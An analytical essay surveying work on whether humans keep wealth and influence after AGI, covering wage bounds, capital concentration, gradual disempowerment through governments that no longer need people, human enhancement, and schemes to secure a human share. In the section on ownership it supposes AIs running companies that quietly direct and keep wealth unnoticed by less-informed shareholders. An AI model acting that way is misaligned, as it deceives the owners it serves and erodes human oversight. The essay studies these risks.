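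*How Could AI Eliminate Humanity?* (2026) describes a future in which humans stay numerous and prosperous but have no meaningful say in where civilisation goes. It counts this as permanent disempowerment only if they also have no realistic way to regain their influence. If humans held 1 per cent of the stars, each person would be extremely rich, but AIs with the other 99 per cent would win any vote weighted by resources. Votes don't have to be weighted that way, since in today's democracies a citizen who owns nothing has as many votes as a billionaire.

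The chance to grow depends on the size of the share, but less than one might expect. If energy use grew by 2.3 per cent a year, it would reach the Sun's output in about 1,350 years. The other 4 × 10^20 stars would allow only

ln(4 × 10^20) / ln(1.023) ≈ 2,100 years

more, even if energy could cross space instantly. So a single star allows almost 40 per cent of the years of steady growth that all of them would. But the whole endowment could support 4 × 10^20 times as many people, and its owners could save fuel for long after the Sun had burned out. The loss is therefore vast for someone who counts all the lives that could exist, and much smaller for someone who asks how far a person alive today could develop.

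The word "disempowerment" best describes a loss of influence. People with one star that nobody can take from them have more control over their lives than people with a galaxy that their guardians can take back. Whether a small share would disempower humans therefore depends largely on whether they would earn it, own it or rely on a government to provide it.

### What people could earn

Restrepo (2025), in *We Won't be Missed*, works out what would happen to wages if computers could do every job. Pascual Restrepo is an economist at Yale and a member of Anthropic's Economic Advisory Council. His main result is that, in the long run, no employer would pay a worker more than the value of the computing that could replace that worker:

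wage ≤ *A* × *C*

where *C* is the amount of computing it takes to do the person's work and *A* is the value of what one unit of computing can produce. If the computing that could replace an accountant would earn $30 an hour doing something else, the accountant cannot charge more than $30.

Restrepo calls work a bottleneck if the economy can't keep growing without more of it, as with producing energy. He calls other work, such as live performance, supplementary. Computers would eventually do every kind of bottleneck work, sometimes alongside people. People might keep some supplementary work to themselves, but only because it paid too little to be worth automating.

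The economy would keep growing as computing grew, but wages would stop rising, so labour's share of income would approach zero. Restrepo puts the world's computing at about 10^21 operations a second, from a 2023 estimate, and a brain's at 10^16 to 10^18. At the lower figure, 8 billion brains amount to 8 × 10^25, so the world's computing would have to double about 16 times before labour's maximum share fell to half. If computing reached 10^54 operations a second, a long-run total he cites as possible, labour's share would be less than one part in 10^28. The fall could come much sooner, because doing someone's job may take far less computing than matching their brain.

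Restrepo nevertheless argues that total wages would be at least as high as before AGI. A representative group of workers could always set up a zone without AI and produce what they used to, so employers in a competitive market would not pay them less than that. Individual workers' wages could still fall sharply, for example if software suddenly became able to do the last task that only they could do.

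The argument assumes that only computing and skill are scarce, but workers in an AI-free zone would also need land. The world has about 0.2 hectares of cropland per person. If solar panels on that land produced 10 watts per square metre, they would supply 20 kilowatts, enough for about ten leading AI chips. If ten chips did more valuable work than one person, their owner could outbid that person for the land that grows their food. Restrepo replies that AI would help increase the supply of land and energy, and that people would receive the rent because they own the land. The rent would help only people who own land.

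### What people could own

In *Capital in the 22nd Century* (2025), economist Philip Trammell and podcast host Dwarkesh Patel expect those who own capital when full automation arrives to end up with almost everything. They argue that until now, accumulating capital has tended to limit inequality. A worker with two hands gains little from a third hammer, so as owners acquired more hammers, the return on each fell and wages rose. Robots that need no workers would remove that limit.

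Small differences in saving would then lead to very large differences in wealth. Suppose capital earned 100 per cent a year and two people started with equal amounts. If one reinvested everything and the other spent a tenth of their income, the first would be 13 times richer after 50 years.

The starting point is already very unequal. The Gini coefficient is 0 if everyone has the same amount and 1 if one person has everything. Trammell and Patel put it at 0.42 for American incomes, 0.75 for wealth and over 0.9 for publicly traded shares. About a quarter of Americans have no wealth or owe more than they own. Poor countries would also lose their main way of catching up, combining imported machines with cheap labour. So the equal shares in the table of stars are only averages, and many people might get nothing.

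Economic Forces' *Will AI Prove Piketty Right?* (2026) separates the assumptions behind this forecast, including one about how fast equipment wears out. If robots lasted only two years, their owners would have to spend much of their income replacing them.

Trammell and Patel describe a future in which at least some humans own everything, but Millidge doubts that even this would last. Europe's landed aristocrats held most of the capital and political power when the Industrial Revolution began, and they lost their dominance within 200 years. Much of the growth came from new kinds of business that they did not own. Investors today cannot buy a share of every start-up either, and managers usually know far more about a company than its shareholders do. AIs that ran new industries could keep a little of the wealth they created and reinvest it.

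How much this matters depends on how fast humans lose their share. Suppose humans begin by owning everything, and AIs take over a fixed fraction of the human share each time the economy doubles. If energy use doubled along with the economy, it would reach the Sun's output after 44 doublings and the output of all the stars within reach after about 112.

| Human share lost at each doubling | Left after 10 doublings | After 44 | After 112 |
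|---|---|---|---|
| 1% | 90% | 64% | 32% |
| 10% | 35% | 1% | 0.00075% |
| 50% | 0.1% | 6 × 10^-12 % | 2 × 10^-32 % |

A loss of 1 per cent per doubling would do little harm, because growth would run out of stars before the losses added up. But Millidge thinks that established owners have usually captured less than half of the value created in such periods. In the table's last row, the human fraction halves whenever the total doubles, so humans keep exactly as much as they started with but end up owning almost none of the universe. Millidge expects people to become much richer while their share shrinks towards zero.

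Millidge disagrees with Trammell and Patel mainly about whether AIs could accumulate wealth of their own. Factory owners overtook dukes because the law let them keep their profits. Trammell and Patel expect this kind of turnover to end when the entrepreneurs are machines that somebody owns. But an AI that ran a company could direct its money without owning it, and shareholders who understood the business less well might not notice. Some aristocrats also kept their wealth. The Duke of Westminster's family still owns a large part of central London, where newcomers could not create more land.

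### Governments that no longer need people

Owners need courts and police to protect their property, and people without property may need a government to support them. In *Gradual Disempowerment*, Kulveit, Douglas and colleagues (2025) argue that states, markets and culture serve people fairly well partly because they need people to function. Each small improvement in AI could weaken that dependence, even if no AI ever tried to seize power.

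Taxes are the clearest case. In rich countries, about half of tax revenue comes from income tax and social security contributions, mostly on wages, so governments have reason to want their citizens healthy, educated and employed. If AI companies paid most of the tax, governments would have less reason to care about this. Governments also need soldiers, who sometimes refuse orders to act against their own people, as some Soviet troops did during the attempted coup of 1991. Robots might obey such orders. And if AI drafted and applied the laws, fewer officials could resist a bad one.

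These changes would reinforce one another. Companies that no longer needed workers would press for laws that suited them, and a government funded by their taxes would be inclined to agree. People who got their news and friendship from AI might find it harder to organise against this. They could vote for a state income to replace their wages, but Kulveit and colleagues point out that this only shifts the burden to the state. People would then depend entirely on a government that no longer depended on them. At first they might live better than before and lose only relative power. Later they might be unable to afford necessities that machines also used, such as land and energy.

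Countries that live on oil offer a rough comparison. *Position* (2026), which proposes taxing the tokens, or pieces of text, that AI models process, says that most citizens of Venezuela, Saudi Arabia and Oman live in abject poverty, but Saudi Arabia and Oman are in fact fairly prosperous. Saudi Arabia is better evidence that people can keep their welfare without having influence, since its citizens pay no income tax on their wages but cannot elect their government. Norway has done much better on both welfare and influence. It was already a democracy when it found oil, and it has saved about $2 trillion for its citizens. But Norway still needs its people to work and pay taxes, so it has not yet faced the situation that Kulveit and colleagues fear.

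In *Why do we need social singularity?* (2026), Petr Jedlička of the Czech Academy of Sciences objects that the theory describes a society sliding towards catastrophe without serious opposition. Jedlička says the theory includes the feedback that makes things worse but omits the feedback that would slow them down. People respond to what they expect as well as to what has happened. A bank can fail because its customers believe it will, and fear of losing power to AI could likewise produce mass movements, new laws or violent conflict long before the machines were ready. Jedlička calls such an upheaval a social singularity.

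This is a good reason to doubt any smooth forecast, but it does not show that the opposition would win. A general strike is a powerful threat now because, as Restrepo says, the economy would collapse if half of us stopped working, but in the world he describes nobody would notice. Opposition would therefore have to succeed while employers and governments still needed people, and in different countries at roughly the same time.

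Retired people offer a more encouraging precedent. Most produce little for sale, yet governments in rich countries spend around 8 per cent of national income on their pensions. Retirees can vote, and workers support the system because they expect to retire themselves. It is less clear that AIs, or the few people who owned them, would have a similar reason to support people who produce little.

Trammell and Patel think democracy could outlast the need for labour, because people may get power from being able to destroy things as well as from being able to produce them. They point out that AI might make dangerous weapons such as engineered viruses more widely available. But a population that relied on the threat of using such weapons would give its rulers a strong reason to watch and disarm it, and one reckless person could carry out the threat.

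### How long enhanced people would be needed

Enhancement would make people harder to replace by raising *C*, which in Restrepo's formula is the amount of computing needed to do a person's work. If it raised everyone's *C* a thousandfold, the most that people could earn would also rise a thousandfold, permanently. Labour's share of income would still approach zero, but the fall would start about ten doublings of computing later, since 2^10 is roughly 1,000. If the world's computing doubled every year, the delay would be about ten years, which is less time than an enhanced child would take to grow up.

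If enhanced people could do something that AI could not do at any price, they would remain essential until AI learned to do it. That advantage might be valuable during the transition, but it could not last once AI could develop new technology without human help. Enhanced people would remain essential indefinitely only if AGI were banned or never built.

### Unenhanced people beside enhanced ones

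If AGI did not arrive, unenhanced people might still worry about competition from enhanced ones. Hänni's reason for optimism in *Positives of a future with human capability improvement over an AI future* is that all humans cost about the same to raise and feed.

That could keep ordinary people in work. Suppose an enhanced woman can earn $600 an hour in research and could do a nurse's work three times as fast as an ordinary nurse. A hospital would have to pay her $600 to do three hours' worth of nursing in an hour, so an ordinary nurse would be cheaper at anything less than $200 an hour. If the hospital could instead rent an equally fast AI for $3 an hour, the ordinary nurse could charge no more than $1 an hour. AI could be that cheap because a company can keep making copies of it, whereas enhanced people have only so many working hours.

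This protection would weaken as enhanced people became common. If they filled every research job, the next enhanced person might accept $60 an hour to work as a nurse, and the ordinary nurse could then charge no more than $20.

Hänni also expects enhanced and ordinary people to share interests. Both would need the same air and food, so enhanced people would be unlikely to make the environment unliveable for everyone else. Explaining a task to an ordinary colleague would take them less effort than it might take an AI. A law against tricking an enhanced child's parents out of their property would also protect the Amish. These are reasons to expect ordinary people to remain safe and employed, but ordinary people might still have little influence if enhanced people held nearly all the senior positions.

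One reader of Hänni's note fears a permanent division into a very clever caste and everyone else. Benson-Tilsen agrees that this would probably be quite bad, but expects a broad continuum for at least the first few generations. Methods would improve gradually, and older ones would spread as the newest became stronger. Some parents would want only to prevent disease, while others would choose as much intelligence as they could get. Human intelligence would probably also reach a temporary ceiling, which would give latecomers time to catch up. Parents also could not choose a child's IQ exactly, because much of it depends on chance, upbringing and genetic effects that nobody can yet use.

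Benson-Tilsen admits the last argument needs numbers. The table compares a randomly chosen enhanced person with a randomly chosen unenhanced one, assuming IQ has the usual standard deviation of 15 points within each group.

| Average gain from enhancement | Chance that the enhanced person scores higher |
|---|---|
| 5.7 points (best of ten embryos) | 61% |
| 15 points | 76% |
| 50 points | 99% |
| 105 points (+7 SD) | 99.99996% |

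Unpredictability would therefore blur the difference between the groups if the gains were small, but not if they were as large as Benson-Tilsen wants. With gains that large, there would be a continuum only if many people fell in between. Some would be children of mixed couples, since a child with one enhanced parent would inherit about half of the genetic gain on average. If enhanced people mostly married one another, there would be far fewer of these children.

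Benson-Tilsen thinks strong enhancement could eventually cost $5,000 to $25,000 a child. Enhancing all of the roughly 130 million children born each year would then cost between $650 billion and $3.3 trillion. The world as a whole could afford that, but even $5,000 is several years' income for many families. He proposes publishing the science openly, having clinics compete, and giving parents government vouchers to spend on whichever changes they choose. He does not want officials to choose the changes, because he thinks that would be too close to eugenics.

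These measures might not prevent the kind of lasting economic divide a reader had asked him about. Families that paid for the first version would have a head start of a generation or more, and their children might earn enough to buy better versions for the grandchildren. Trammell and Patel expect genes to matter much less to people's incomes after full automation, because parents would pass on wealth instead. Without AGI, rich parents could pass on both. Vouchers would narrow the gap only if they covered methods nearly as good as those rich families used.

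### What could secure a share

People could try to establish legal claims before anyone reached the resources. A claim to one billionth of the reachable universe would take almost nothing from the other owners, and it would give each person 50 stars if people divided it equally. But legal rights last only while somebody powerful enforces them. In 1868 the United States signed a treaty that guaranteed the Black Hills to the Sioux. After prospectors found gold there, the government took the land in 1877. The Supreme Court awarded compensation a century later, but the Sioux did not get the land back.

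In the discussion under *Permanent Disempowerment is the Baseline*, Nesov suggests that humanity's share could be a portion of the computing done throughout the reachable universe. People might then have no territory to defend. They could live very well inside such a system, but they would have no obvious way to stop its operators from reducing their portion.

A claim on income might be easier to set up on Earth. Restrepo suggests treating computing as a public resource, like land, and distributing the returns widely. *Position* urges governments to tax AI tokens before governments lose their reasons to serve citizens. Future governments could reverse either policy. Alaska, for example, has paid its residents a yearly dividend from its oil fund since 1982, but in 2016 the governor cut it by about half to help close a budget gap.

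Owners could also move their capital abroad. If capital earned 5 per cent a year and investors put all new money into a country with lower taxes, that country would have twice as much capital as its rival in about a decade. Trammell and Patel point out that at 100 per cent a year, this would take one year. Machines might also work at sea or in space, outside any country's borders. A worldwide tax would solve this, but a country that refused to join might attract so much capital that it soon outgrew all the others combined and could ignore their sanctions.

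Bargaining would work best while machines still needed human workers, power stations and permission to build. An agreement would be hard to maintain once people had nothing left to withhold. Trammell and Patel hope that AIs may commit themselves more reliably than humans can. But people would have to know that the commitment was genuine, and the AIs that made it might not be in charge later. Companies and governments would also be tempted to give up humanity's bargaining power for a temporary lead over their rivals.

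A pause on AGI would preserve that bargaining power while it lasted, and the delay would lose only a negligible share of galaxies. But people would still have to agree before the pause ended on who would own the galaxies afterwards. They might also lose control during the pause. Kulveit and colleagues expect incremental improvements in AI to gradually reduce human influence, and a ban that covered only AGI would let companies and governments keep replacing people with less capable machines.
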